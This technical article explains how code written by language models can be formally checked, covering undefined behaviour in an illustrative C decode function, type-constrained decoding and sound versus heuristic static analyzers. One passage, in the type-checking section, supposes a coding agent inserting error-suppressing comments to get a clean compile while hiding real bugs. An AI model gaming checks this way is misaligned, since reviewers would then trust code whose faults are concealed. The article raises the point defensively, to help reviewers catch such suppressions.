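# Formally checking code written by language models in C, Rust and other mainstream languages

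## The task, the kinds of checker and one example

Formal checking uses mathematical reasoning about a program's text to decide whether any execution can break a stated rule. Engineers have applied it for decades to code that people wrote, mostly where failure has serious consequences, but language models now write much of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Generated code is usually in languages such as C, Rust, Python and TypeScript, so a formal tool helps only if it accepts unmodified code in those languages.

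The task is to decide whether to accept a function or patch written by a language model. Usually a person reads the code first, but reviewers have not kept up with the volume of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that time, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%. The volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, although developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem.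 The study covers a single, unusually keen firm, but the trend matches a survey of 239 people in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), where 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

A formal check could take over part of that reading, but it needs a *property* to check, meaning a statement about the code such as "no read outside the buffer" or "the output is sorted". Generated code rarely comes with properties. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined an operating system and a compiler that language models had largely written. They describe a recurring pattern in which a helper function reads bytes without checking that they exist. Every caller in the project happens to supply enough bytes, but nothing in the source records that callers must do so.

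### Properties that the language supplies

Even when a program has no specification, the language itself supplies some properties to check. The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, such as reading past the end of an array. It calls the result *undefined behaviour*, which it defines as behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". A compiled program that performs such an operation may do anything. The absence of undefined behaviour is therefore a meaningful property for every C program, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

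Undefined behaviour does more damage than an ordinary wrong result, because compilers assume that it never happens. In *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda gives the example of a programmer who guards a signed integer addition with the test `x + 1 > x`. The test can be false only if the addition overflows, and signed overflow is undefined, so many compilers delete the test. Svoboda adds that such bugs often stay hidden at the low optimisation levels used during development, so they can slip past many tests. The C committee study group that produced the paper holds that a program loses its guarantees only once it has entered an undefined state, so a program with a latent fault behaves correctly until an input triggers the fault.

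### The decode function

The following C function, made up for illustration, parses a message that consists of a 32-bit count `n` and then `n` 32-bit words, each with its least significant byte first. The caller passes a pointer to the message and the message's length in bytes, and gets back a newly allocated array of the words.

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>

uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
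    return p[0] | (p[1] << 8) | (p[2] << 16) | (p[3] << 24);
}

uint32_t *decode(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (len < 4)
        return NULL;
    uint32_t n = read_u32(buf);
    uint32_t *out = malloc(n * sizeof(uint32_t));
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = read_u32(buf + 4 + 4 * i);
    return out;
}
```

Given the twelve bytes `02 00 00 00 07 00 00 00 09 00 00 00`, `decode` correctly returns the words 7 and 9. A reviewer in a hurry might well approve the function without noticing its four faults.

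The missing length check: nothing compares `n` with `len`. A 12-byte message has room for two words. If its count field holds 3, the third pass through the loop reads bytes 12 to 15, which lie past the end of the buffer. Of the 2^32 counts that the field can hold, only 0, 1 and 2 keep the reads inside this message. The standard's own list of undefined behaviours, which SEI's *Undefined Behavior* reproduces, covers such reads under several entries on pointers and subscripts that leave their array. (SEI is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes the CERT rules for secure C.)

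`decode` does not check whether `malloc`, the library function that reserves memory, has returned a null pointer, as it does when it cannot meet a request. `decode` then tries to write through that pointer. An attacker can trigger this with a large count, since the largest possible count requests almost 16 GiB on a 64-bit machine. SEI records a vulnerability in Adobe Flash that began in a similar way. The attacker controlled a signed number that Flash passed to `calloc`, which also reserves memory. C converted a negative value into an enormous size, and `calloc` returned null.

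Whether the size calculation wraps depends on the machine. `size_t`, C's unsigned type for sizes, has 32 bits on some processors and 64 on others, and `n * sizeof(uint32_t)` is computed in that width. For n = 2^30 the true product is 2^32, which a 32-bit `size_t` cannot hold. The result wraps to 0, `decode` reserves nothing, and the first pass through the loop writes a word outside the empty block. Every larger count also wraps to a size that is too small. With a 64-bit `size_t` the product always fits, so a developer who tests only on a 64-bit laptop will never see the problem. The undefined behaviour is the write outside the block, since C defines unsigned wrapping. SEI warns that an undersized allocation can lead to a buffer overflow and let an attacker run arbitrary code.

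The sign-bit shift is in `read_u32`. Although `p[3]` has an unsigned 8-bit type, C converts operands smaller than `int` to signed `int` before shifting them. Where `int` has 32 bits, shifting a byte of 128 left by 24 places gives 2^31, one more than the largest `int`, and the standard leaves the result undefined. Casting `p[3]` to `uint32_t` before the shift fixes this. The fault is the least visible of the four, and it occurs in practice. Sun and colleagues confirmed it in two functions of VibeOS, a 15,000-line operating system in C that people wrote with substantial help from a language model. In *Ghosts and Demons*, Uecker (2026) counts 36 kinds of undefined behaviour that the committee had voted to remove from the next C standard by March 2026. The signed left shift is not among them, and Uecker's listed remedy for it is a run-time check that stops the program.

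The faults interact, so a quick repair is risky. An obvious fix for the missing length check is to reject the message when `n * sizeof(uint32_t) > len - 4`, but on a 32-bit machine a count of 2^30 passes this test too, because the product is again 0. Writing the test as `n > (len - 4) / 4` avoids the multiplication. Any count that passes this version gives a product that fits, so it prevents both the size wrap and the bad reads. SEI's *INT18-C. Evaluate integer expressions in a larger size* recommends either this kind of rearrangement or arithmetic in a wider type. Neither repair fixes the unchecked allocation or the sign-bit shift.

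### From one execution to all of them

Each test runs `decode` on one message and checks only that execution. There are 2^96 different 12-byte messages, around 8 × 10^28, and more of every other length, so no practical number of tests can show that a fault is absent. Tests can still find the missing length check fairly easily because nearly every random count triggers the fault, although they may miss it if the program reads a few stray bytes without crashing. A formal check leaves the contents of the message unknown and covers all the possibilities together.

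Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, give the general form of the question for one family of tools. Let E be a formula that describes every execution of the program under the chosen limits and assumptions, and let P be the property. The tool looks for a solution of

E ∧ ¬P

that is, an execution which the program allows and which breaks the property. A solution contains concrete inputs, and these form a *counterexample*. If there is no solution, the property holds in every execution that E describes.

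The size wrap shows how this works on a small scale. Take the property "the reserved block has room for n words" and a 32-bit `size_t`, and write s for the size that `malloc` receives. A violation is any solution of

s = 4n mod 2^32, 0 ≤ n < 2^32, s < 4n

and n = 2^30 with s = 0 is one. For a 64-bit `size_t`, the first equation becomes s = 4n mod 2^64. Since 4n is always below 2^34, s equals 4n and no solution exists. One short formula has settled more than four billion cases for each machine, and nobody has run the program. The tool that finds such solutions, or establishes that there are none, is an *SMT solver* (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories). It decides whether any values make a logical formula over integers, bit vectors or arrays true, and returns the values if so.

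A *sound* checker never passes code that violates the property, provided its stated assumptions hold. A *false alarm* is a reported fault that no real execution can produce. Achieving soundness or avoiding false alarms is trivial alone, since a tool can do the first by rejecting every program and the second by passing every program. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, so real tools also need a way to return no verdict.

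Sun and colleagues found all of these outcomes when they compared established verifiers. Their first set had 27 tasks from a C library by Amazon Web Services, 20 safe and 7 faulty. CBMC, a checker for C, proved 18 of the safe tasks, caught all 7 faults and gave no verdict on the other two tasks. CPAchecker, which reasons about a simplified version of the program and refines it as needed, raised one false alarm and reached no verdict on 17 tasks. ESBMC, which relies on SMT solvers, raised three false alarms. On a second set of 29 Linux driver programs, all with a reachable error, ESBMC also declared one program safe, which shows that a tool designed to be sound can still give an unsound result in a particular run.

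### Six families of checker

*HarnessLLM* (2026), which presents a way to prepare Rust code for checking, roughly divides the field into program analysis, deductive verification and bounded model checking. It says that deductive verification gives stronger assurance but takes a lot of manual effort, and that bounded model checking is automated and has become popular for memory safety. It also says that program analysis finds many bugs without sound guarantees, but this is true of only some static analyzers, which examine code without running it. A *heuristic bug finder* aims to report likely faults with few false alarms, and code may still have faults when it reports none. A *sound analyzer* covers every execution but raises more false alarms. In its list of tools for the rule on allocation sizes, SEI credits the analyzer Astrée with reporting all undefined behaviour that results from invalid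 memory accesses, but says that another analyzer, Coverity Prevent, cannot discover every violation of the rule.

The other families differ mostly in what they require. *Bounded model checking* unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, the *unwinding bound*, and passes the result to a solver. It usually needs a *harness*, a small driver that calls a function with arbitrary inputs that satisfy stated assumptions. It may also need *environment models*, simplified stand-ins for code or hardware the function depends on. Kolyakov and colleagues point out that too low a bound or too restrictive a stand-in can hide a real defect, while too permissive a stand-in produces false alarms.

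A *deductive verifier* needs a *contract*, which states a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the function then guarantees. It also needs hints for the proof, chiefly loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through a loop. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) describes how Verus, a verifier for Rust, turns all of this into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Sun and colleagues say that such tools typically give no concrete counterexample when a proof fails. An *equivalence checker* needs no contract because it compares new code with the original.

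| Family | What a person supplies | What comes out | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Types, where the language asks for them | Errors at compile time | The code obeys the language's type rules, which in C do not cover buffer lengths |
| Heuristic bug finder | The source code and perhaps a choice of rules | Warnings about likely faults | The tool recognised no fault; nothing is proven |
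| Sound analyzer | The source code and assumptions about inputs and environment | Alarms, some of them false | No execution within the assumptions violates the property |
| Bounded model checker | A harness, an unwinding bound and any environment models; extra properties are optional | A counterexample, a pass or a timeout | No violation exists within the bound and the assumptions |
| Deductive verifier | Contracts, loop invariants and other proof hints | A proof, or the conditions that the tool could not prove | The function meets its contract for every input that the precondition allows, however often its loops run |
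| Equivalence checker | The original program and the new one | A proof, a differing input or no verdict | The new program does only what the original allowed, within any bounds the tool sets |

Every pass in the last column also depends on the *trusted base*, meaning the tool, the compiler and anything else that must be correct but has not been checked.

A checker can find all four faults in `decode` by looking for undefined behaviour, since each fault leads to it. This would not catch a language model's misreading of the message format. If `read_u32` took the most significant byte first, with all the necessary casts and checks, it would have no undefined behaviour but would return the wrong numbers. Before a checker could reject it, someone would have to state the right numbers in an assertion or a contract, or supply an older program that computes them correctly.

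## Ruling out errors with types while the code is generated

The formal check that takes the least work is type checking, which many projects already do every time they compile. A *type* describes a set of values and what a program may do with them, such as "number" or "function from a string to a boolean". The type checker applies fixed rules to the program. If `a` and `b` are numbers, then `a + b` is a number, and if `f` takes a string, then `f(x)` is acceptable only when `x` is a string. If every expression gets a type under these rules, this amounts to a proof that no execution applies an operation to the wrong kind of value. The proof covers every execution because the rules depend on types rather than particular values. For the same reason, the checker rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

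The language already defines the property being checked, so nobody has to write a specification. The property is much more useful in some languages than in others. A C compiler can accept `decode` with all four of its faults. Three other popular languages compare as follows.

| | TypeScript | Python with a type checker | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass rules out | Arguments of the wrong type, misspelt members and, under strict settings, unhandled null values | Much the same, but only where the code has annotations | All of these and, in safe code, use of freed memory and unsynchronised access from two threads |
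| Openings | `any`, `as` casts, the `!` operator, `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` comments | `Any`, `cast`, `# type: ignore` comments, functions without annotations | `unsafe` blocks, including those inside libraries |
| Reading past the end of an array | Gives `undefined`, although the expression has type `number` by default | Raises an exception | Stops with a panic, Rust's controlled crash |

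Rust goes furthest because its compiler also tracks which part of a program may use a piece of memory, and for how long. In an example from *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), a generated function keeps a reference, `tag`, to the first few bytes of a string, deletes those bytes from the string, and then reads `tag`. In C, a pointer used this way would point at the wrong data. Rust rejects the program because `tag` is still in use when the string changes.

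TypeScript and Rust both have features that weaken these guarantees. In TypeScript, a cast such as `x as User` makes the compiler treat `x` as a `User` without proving that it is one. The compiler also skips most checks wherever a value of type `any` is used. The standard function `JSON.parse` returns such a value, so the data it parses goes unchecked unless the program validates it. In Rust, an `unsafe` block lets code dereference raw pointers, and the guarantees for the surrounding safe code then depend on that block being correct.

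For a coding agent, as for a person, the quickest way to clear a type error is often to silence it. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent cannot fix an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a `@ts-expect-error` comment, and it marks real bugs for a person to review. This use is sensible, but an agent that only has to get a clean compile could just as easily use the comment to hide a bug. A reviewer can search a patch for new casts and error-suppressing comments in seconds, which seems well worth doing before relying on a passing type check.

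### The decode function in safe Rust

A direct translation of `decode` into safe Rust looks like this.

```rust
fn read_u32(p: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    p[0] as u32 | (p[1] as u32) << 8 | (p[2] as u32) << 16 | (p[3] as u32) << 24
}

fn decode(buf: &[u8]) -> Option<Vec<u32>> {
    if buf.len() < 4 {
        return None;
    }
    let n = read_u32(buf) as usize;
    let mut out = Vec::with_capacity(n);
    for i in 0..n {
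        out.push(read_u32(&buf[4 + 4 * i..]));
    }
    Some(out)
}
```

The type `&[u8]` is a *slice*, a pointer together with a length, and Rust checks every index against that length at run time. The code itself still lacks the length check, so given the 12-byte message with a count of 3, the third pass calls `read_u32` with an empty slice, and `p[0]` panics. An attacker can still crash the program but can no longer make it read neighbouring memory.

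The two allocation faults also turn into crashes. `Vec::with_capacity` panics if the size in bytes is too large for the machine's address range, so a count of 2^30 on a 32-bit machine no longer produces an empty block. If an allocation fails, Rust stops the program. The compiler would reject the sign-bit shift, because Rust never widens a byte implicitly and the C expression without its casts would have the wrong type for the function's result.

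A safer version uses `buf.get(4 + 4 * i..8 + 4 * i)?`, which makes `decode` return `None` when the bytes are missing. The type checker accepts both versions, so proving that no input can trigger a panic requires another tool, such as the bounded model checker Kani.

In TypeScript, the same loop can return wrong data instead of crashing, which is worse. Reading past the end of a byte array gives `undefined`, and the bitwise operators convert that to 0. A direct translation would therefore pass the type checker under default settings and return the words 7, 9 and a 0 that isn't in the input.

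### Checking each token as it appears

A type checker normally runs on a finished program. *Type-constrained decoding* applies the same rules while the language model is still generating the program. A language model produces *tokens*, fragments of text usually a few characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the *decoder*, an ordinary program around the model, samples one. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) changes the sampling as follows.

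1. The decoder samples a token and tentatively adds it to the program so far.
2. A *completion engine* checks whether some continuation would turn the result into a well-typed program.
3. If one exists, the token stays. Otherwise the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and samples again from the same distribution.
4. The decoder accepts the end-of-program token only when the program is complete and well-typed.

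Let L be the set of well-typed programs. The engine has to decide membership of the *prefix language*

L^p = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

An ordinary compiler cannot rule out type errors while code is being generated, because it checks only whole programs. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example `1 + myString`, which is ill-typed in the paper's setting if it ends there but well-typed if it continues with `.length`.

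Mündler and colleagues base their method on a *prefix automaton*. It moves between states as it reads characters, and an accepting state means that the text so far is a complete program. Unlike in an ordinary automaton, every reachable state must have a path to an accepting state, so if the automaton can read the text so far, some valid completion exists. Each state also records the variables in scope, their types and the return type of the enclosing function. The automaton reads single characters, so it works with any language model's vocabulary.

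A half-written expression is hard to check when its context requires a particular type. The engine first lists the types that the fragment could have without further operations. If `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, the fragment `x` could still become either. The engine then searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations, such as reading a member, calling a function or applying an operator. If a path leads from one of the listed types to the required type, the engine accepts the fragment. Some members generate ever more complicated function types, so the search would not always end, and a heuristic cuts off the complicated ones. This makes the search incomplete, meaning that it sometimes rejects a valid program, but it is still sound, because any fragment it accepts can be completed to an expression of the required type.

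In one of their cases, CodeLlama 34B, an open-weight language model, is writing a function that tests whether a string holds an integer. It has converted the string to a number called `num` and has written as far as `parseInt(num`. The first argument of `parseInt` must be a string. Here is what happens to the possible continuations.

- `;` breaks the grammar, because the bracket is still open.
- `ber` would make the name `number`, which the program has not declared.
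- `(` would call `num` as a function, and a number is not a function.
- `,` would end the argument while it is still a number. CodeLlama wrote `, 10)` when unconstrained, and a check of grammar alone accepts it.
- `.` survives, because a number has a member `toString`, whose type is a function that returns a string.

After `.toString` the engine still rejects a comma, because the expression is now a function. Adding `()` makes it a string, so the decoder can go on to the next argument.

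### Results on TypeScript

Mündler and colleagues built the engine for a core subset of TypeScript, in about 11,000 lines of Python. They tested six open-weight language models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. When the models wrote solutions from scratch without constraints, 292 HumanEval samples (about 8%) failed to compile. Type constraints cut that to 94. On MBPP the number fell from 248 to 117. A constraint that ruled out every syntax error but no type errors would have left 259 failures on HumanEval and 233 on MBPP, because about 94% of the compile errors came from types.

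The gain in correct programs was much smaller. The share of programs that passed the tests rose in relative terms by 3.5% for new code, 5.0% for translation from Python and 37.0% for repair of programs that did not compile. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, the share for new code rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. The median time per problem rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some compile errors remained because a model that was kept from choosing its most likely token sometimes got stuck in a loop and ran out of time.

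The engine does not cover all of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every unconstrained sample that compiled and regenerated only the failures under constraints. The engine therefore could not break a program that already compiled.

### Other constraints on the decoder

*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, monitor-guided decoding, which intervenes at fewer points. It acts only when the program so far ends in a dot after an object. It then uses the static analysis behind a code editor's autocompletion to find which members exist, and masks every token that does not fit one of them. This guarantees much less than a full type check, but the analysis covers the whole repository and its libraries. On Java methods from 100 real projects, with six attempts each, the method raised the compilation rate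 of the small language model SantaCoder from 60% to 73%.

ChopChop lets its user define the rules by supplying a grammar and a set of functions called *pruners*. The tool represents all possible completions of a prefix as one compact, cyclic structure. The pruners remove completions that break a rule, and the decoder rejects a token if no completions remain. The TypeScript pruner keeps every well-typed program in the subset it covers but fails to reject some prefixes that have no well-typed completion, whereas the engine of Mündler and colleagues errs in the opposite direction.

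Nagy and colleagues ran both tools on 72 simple problems at five sampling temperatures, for 360 runs per language model. With CodeLlama-13B, 259 programs compiled without constraints, 319 with ChopChop's type rules, and 347 with the older tool, which covers more of TypeScript. With grammar constraints alone, the number dropped to 236. Nagy and colleagues attribute this drop to their small grammar, which blocks valid code outside the subset of TypeScript it covers.

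Later work covers other languages and properties. *TreeCoder* (2025) constrains generation with rust-analyzer, the tool behind many editors' Rust support, and reports that the share of compilable Rust programs rose from 63.8% to 88.3%. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks more than types in C. Its decoder translates the partial program into logical formulas and uses a solver to check for null pointers, division by zero and uninitialised variables. In one generated function, removing the line `assert(arr)` made the decoder reject the bracket in `arr[`, because nothing then showed that `arr` was not null.

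A rule like this should catch the unchecked `malloc` in `decode`, but it would not catch the read past the buffer, because the system does not represent the contents and extent of memory. The guarantee was also weaker in the experiments, because the decoder accepted a token whenever the solver returned no result within five seconds, leaving any mistake to be found by later checks.

### Whether masking does harm

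Masking a token forces the language model to continue with one it rated less likely, and the rest of its output builds on that choice. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They reran the TypeScript engine on the same six language models, this time constraining every sample from the start, with ten runs per setting.

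Unconstrained decoding produced more correct programs in every setting but two, where the difference was not significant. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The share of its programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, because some constrained runs hit the time or token limit. The 2025 gains are consistent with these results because they came only from samples that had already failed. The results suggest using this engine only as a fallback.

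Much of the harm seems to come from the engine rejecting valid code. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. One of them calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that is defined further down the file, which TypeScript allows but the engine does not support. Under constraints, the language model wrote `is`, could not complete the name as `isPalindrome`, and called the built-in function `isNaN` instead. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

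To separate the effect of masking from that of an incomplete grammar, Biagiola and colleagues ran tests on TOML, a configuration format simple enough for a complete grammar. This grammar raised Gemma 2 2B's exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. When they then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, with most runs timing out. Strong language models apparently gain little from such a constraint and can lose a great deal if it is slightly wrong.

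Even a complete constraint can only block the next token, not change an earlier one. In the Rust example with `tag`, the mistake is the line that creates the reference. Masking has no effect until two lines later, when the language model is about to write `tag.`, and it then leaves the model only awkward ways to continue.

### Whether strong language models still need help

A second objection is that current language models make few type errors and can fix them by running the compiler. The first claim seems true for short TypeScript problems, where code from Qwen2.5 32B, released in 2024, already compiled 98% of the time. Compile errors are more common in harder Rust tasks. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven language models on translating C libraries to Rust and on using recently changed library functions, tasks they chose because compile errors are frequent there. Without feedback,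 51.8% of the translations by Claude Opus 4.8 had at least one compile error.

Companies that sell access to language models generally do not expose the full token probabilities, so masking is not an option for most of these models. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead run the real Rust compiler on unfinished code. A program called the *sealor* first turns the fragment into a complete program. For the fragment that ends in `let prio = tag.`, it keeps the use of `tag`, adds a placeholder that fits any return type and closes the function. The compiler then reports the conflict over `tag`. The system stops generation and restarts it with the fragment and the error message in the prompt, so the language model can change the earlier line. The sealor is designed never to reject code that could still be completed. It has about 5,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 600,000 in the compiler's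 front end.

The table gives results for the translation task. "After" means ordinary compiler feedback on finished code, and "during" adds the checks on unfinished code.

| Language model | Tests passed: none / after / during | Compile errors: none / after / during |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.0% / 61.0% / 62.3% | 51.8% / 7.5% / 2.6% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 35.5% / 61.0% / 61.8% | 46.1% / 3.9% / 1.8% |
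| Kimi K2.7 Code | 23.7% / 39.9% / 53.9% | 65.8% / 38.6% / 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8.3% / 30.3% / 33.3% | 85.5% / 36.0% / 35.1% |

So the second half of the objection is mostly right for the strongest language models. Running the compiler afterwards removes most of their errors, and checking earlier raises the share of tests passed by only about one percentage point. But checking earlier saves time. Averaged over all language models and both tasks, feedback after generation added 283% to the running time, while the combined method added 170%. In the median case, the early check reported an error 3 lines after its source, compared with 89 lines for a check on the finished file. The experiment used a fixed loop, so it does not show how well agents do if they decide when to compile.

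### What well-typed code can still get wrong

Type checking mostly does not show whether a program computes the right result. For instance, it would miss a reversed byte order in `decode`. Rust's standard functions `u32::from_le_bytes` and `u32::from_be_bytes` read four bytes in opposite orders but have identical types, so the program compiles with either one. In TypeScript, `p[3] << 24` gives a negative number when the byte is 128 or more, and the type checker accepts this because the type `number` includes negative numbers.

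Types in these languages also permit endless loops, crashes on unexpected input and, in Rust's optimised builds, integer arithmetic that silently wraps around by default. They can't show that a program checks a user's permissions before it deletes a file, unless someone has designed them to require it. The translation results give a rough measure of the errors that types miss, since about 35% of Opus 4.8's translations compiled but failed the tests (97.4% compiled and 62.3% passed), even with compiler checks during and after generation.

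## Running static analyzers: sound analyzers and heuristic bug finders

Type checking misses all four faults in `decode`, but a static analyzer can look for them as undefined behaviour. The absence of warnings means something very different for a sound analyzer than for a heuristic bug finder.

### Running decode on intervals

Most sound analyzers use *abstract interpretation*, which runs the program on sets of possible values instead of exact ones. The simplest useful sets are intervals. If `x` lies in [0, 10] and `y` in [5, 6], then `x + y` lies in [5, 16], and inside the branch `if (x < 8)` the interval for `x` shrinks to [0, 7]. An interval must contain every value that can occur, though it may also contain some that never do. So if no value in the interval violates the property being checked, no execution of the program can violate it.

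The table traces `decode` on a 64-bit machine, assuming that the missing cast has been added to `read_u32` and that the caller passes a buffer of exactly `len` bytes.

| Point in `decode` | Interval |
|---|---|
| After `if (len < 4)` | `len` in [4, 2^64 − 1] |
| After reading the count | `n` in [0, 2^32 − 1] |
| Inside the loop | `i` in [0, 2^32 − 2] |
| Last byte that each pass reads, at index 4i + 7 | [7, 2^34 − 1] |

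The read is safe only if 4i + 7 < `len`. The index can be as large as 2^34 − 1 and `len` as small as 4, so the analyzer raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, since a 12-byte message with a count of 3 triggers the fault. Without the cast, interval analysis would also detect the sign-bit shift, because `p[3]` lies in [0, 255] and 255 × 2^24 is more than the largest `int`.

Now add the repair from the first section, just after `decode` reads the count:

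```c
if (n > (len - 4) / 4)
    return NULL;
```

No message can now cause a read past the buffer, but an analyzer that uses plain intervals still raises the alarm. The quotient can be anything from 0 to 2^62 − 2, so the test doesn't narrow the intervals for `n` and `len`. Because the analyzer stores each variable's interval separately, it still has to allow for `n` = 2^32 − 1 together with `len` = 4, a pair that the test rejects. It also raises a false alarm for the write to `out[i]`. That write stays inside the allocated block because `i` is less than `n`, but separate intervals can't record that relation.

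A *relational domain* keeps facts that link variables (a domain is the kind of set that the analyzer tracks). The domain of *polyhedra* stores linear inequalities. After the test it holds 4n ≤ len − 4, and inside the loop it also holds i ≤ n − 1. Together these give

4i + 7 ≤ 4(n − 1) + 7 = 4n + 3 ≤ len − 1

so every read stays inside the buffer and the alarm disappears.

The computation needed for polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Octagons* need less computation but hold only constraints of the form l ≤ ±X ± Y ≤ u, which cannot express the factor 4 in 4n. Eva, the abstract interpreter in the open-source C analysis platform Frama-C, offers both. Its manual, *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), describes the link to polyhedra as a proof of concept for small examples. The link tracks integer variables but not pointers.

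It is therefore easier with Eva to avoid the problem by fixing the length. The following entry point passes `decode` every possible 12-byte message at once, because a call to `Frama_C_interval` stands for any integer in the given range.

```c
#include "__fc_builtin.h"

void check_decode(void) {
    uint8_t msg[12];
    for (int i = 0; i < 12; i++)
        msg[i] = Frama_C_interval(0, 255);
    decode(msg, 12);
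}
```

With `len` fixed at 12, the quotient is 2, so the test limits `n` to [0, 2]. Then `i` is at most 1, no read goes past byte 11, and intervals alone are enough to prove the reads safe. Proving the write to `out[i]` safe still requires the relation between `i` and `n`. Eva's `split` annotation analyses each value of an expression separately, by default for up to 100 values, so splitting on `n` should remove that alarm too. The result covers all 2^96 messages of 12 bytes, but not messages of other lengths.

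### Widening at loops

In the general case the loop can run more than four billion times, so the analyzer cannot follow each pass. It computes the interval [0, 0] for `i`, then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. After a few rounds it *widens* the interval by moving the growing bound to a much larger value, then checks that another pass adds nothing new. This guarantees that the analysis ends, but it loses some precision. In an example from Eva's manual, a loop runs 100 times and sometimes sets `y` to twice the counter. Eva computes that `y` is an even number from 0 to 256, though the true maximum is 200.

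A user can ask Eva to analyze the first iterations of a loop one by one, or suggest bounds for it to try when widening. Neither option can make the result wrong. If the user requests too few iterations, Eva approximates the rest, whereas a bounded model checker would leave them unexamined.

### What a sound analyzer needs

According to Bühler and colleagues, a run of Eva that raises no alarms proves that none of the errors it checks for can occur. Astrée, a commercial analyzer for safety-critical C, and MOPSA, an open-source research analyzer for C and Python, aim for the same guarantee. But the proof depends on a good deal of information from the user that does not come with generated code.

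The analysis needs a realistic starting point. If Eva starts directly at `decode`, it assumes by default that `buf` is either null or points to an array of two elements, and it raises alarms unrelated to how the program calls the function. Leaving out values that can occur in the real program is more dangerous, because Eva can then miss errors. The manual describes a program in which one function sets a flag and another does its work only if the flag is set. If the user starts at the second function without specifying that global variables may have changed, Eva assumes the flag is 0 and misses every error in the code that runs only when it is set.

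Eva also needs either the code or a specification for each function that the program calls. If it has neither, it infers the function's behavior from its type, and Bühler and colleagues warn that this often makes the analysis incorrect. Frama-C supplies specifications for the common C library functions, which become part of the trusted base.

Eva assumes a 64-bit processor by default, where the size in `decode` does not wrap. To check code meant for a 32-bit device, the user has to select that machine. Eva's analysis can then include the case of a count of 2^30 with an empty block.

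An alarm also affects later results, because Eva may continue on the assumption that the error did not happen. For example, if `read_u32` still lacks its cast, Eva may consider only values of `p[3]` below 128 after the alarm on the shift, which limits `n` to at most 2^31 − 1. Its later results in `decode` would then hold only for those counts. It is therefore best to fix confirmed faults and rerun the analysis before relying on the rest of the output.

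Eva works best on embedded-style code without threads, and it quickly becomes imprecise on linked lists and other dynamically allocated structures. It also does not check C's strict aliasing rules, which limit how a program may access one object through pointers of different types.

### How heuristic tools decide what to report

Heuristic tools require much less preparation than sound analyzers. Semgrep matches source code in more than 30 languages against syntactic patterns and needs no build, which is why *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used it to compare large sets of human and generated code. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, takes more preparation. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL turns the source into a database that includes data-flow graphs and then runs queries for particular weaknesses.

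| Tool | Reports a fault when | Needs | No warnings means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Astrée, MOPSA | They cannot rule the fault out | An entry point, library specifications and machine settings | No checked error is possible under the stated assumptions |
| CodeQL | A query matches the database | For C, usually a successful build | No query matched |
| Infer | Its rules find a faulty execution | The source and a build command | It found no fault that it was confident enough to report |
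| Clang Static Analyzer | One of the paths it follows leads to a fault | The compiler options for each file | The paths it followed showed no fault |
| Cppcheck | One of its built-in checks matches | Source files | No check matched |
| Semgrep | A pattern matches the source text | Source files and a set of rules | No pattern matched |

Meta's analyzer Infer has moved from sound analysis to bug finding. According to *Outcome Logic* (2024), it began as a tool for proving that a program has no memory errors. Such proofs often failed, either because the computation was too hard or because the code had bugs. A failed proof does not show which, so it is weak evidence for a bug report. The Infer team therefore developed Pulse, an analysis based on a different logic.

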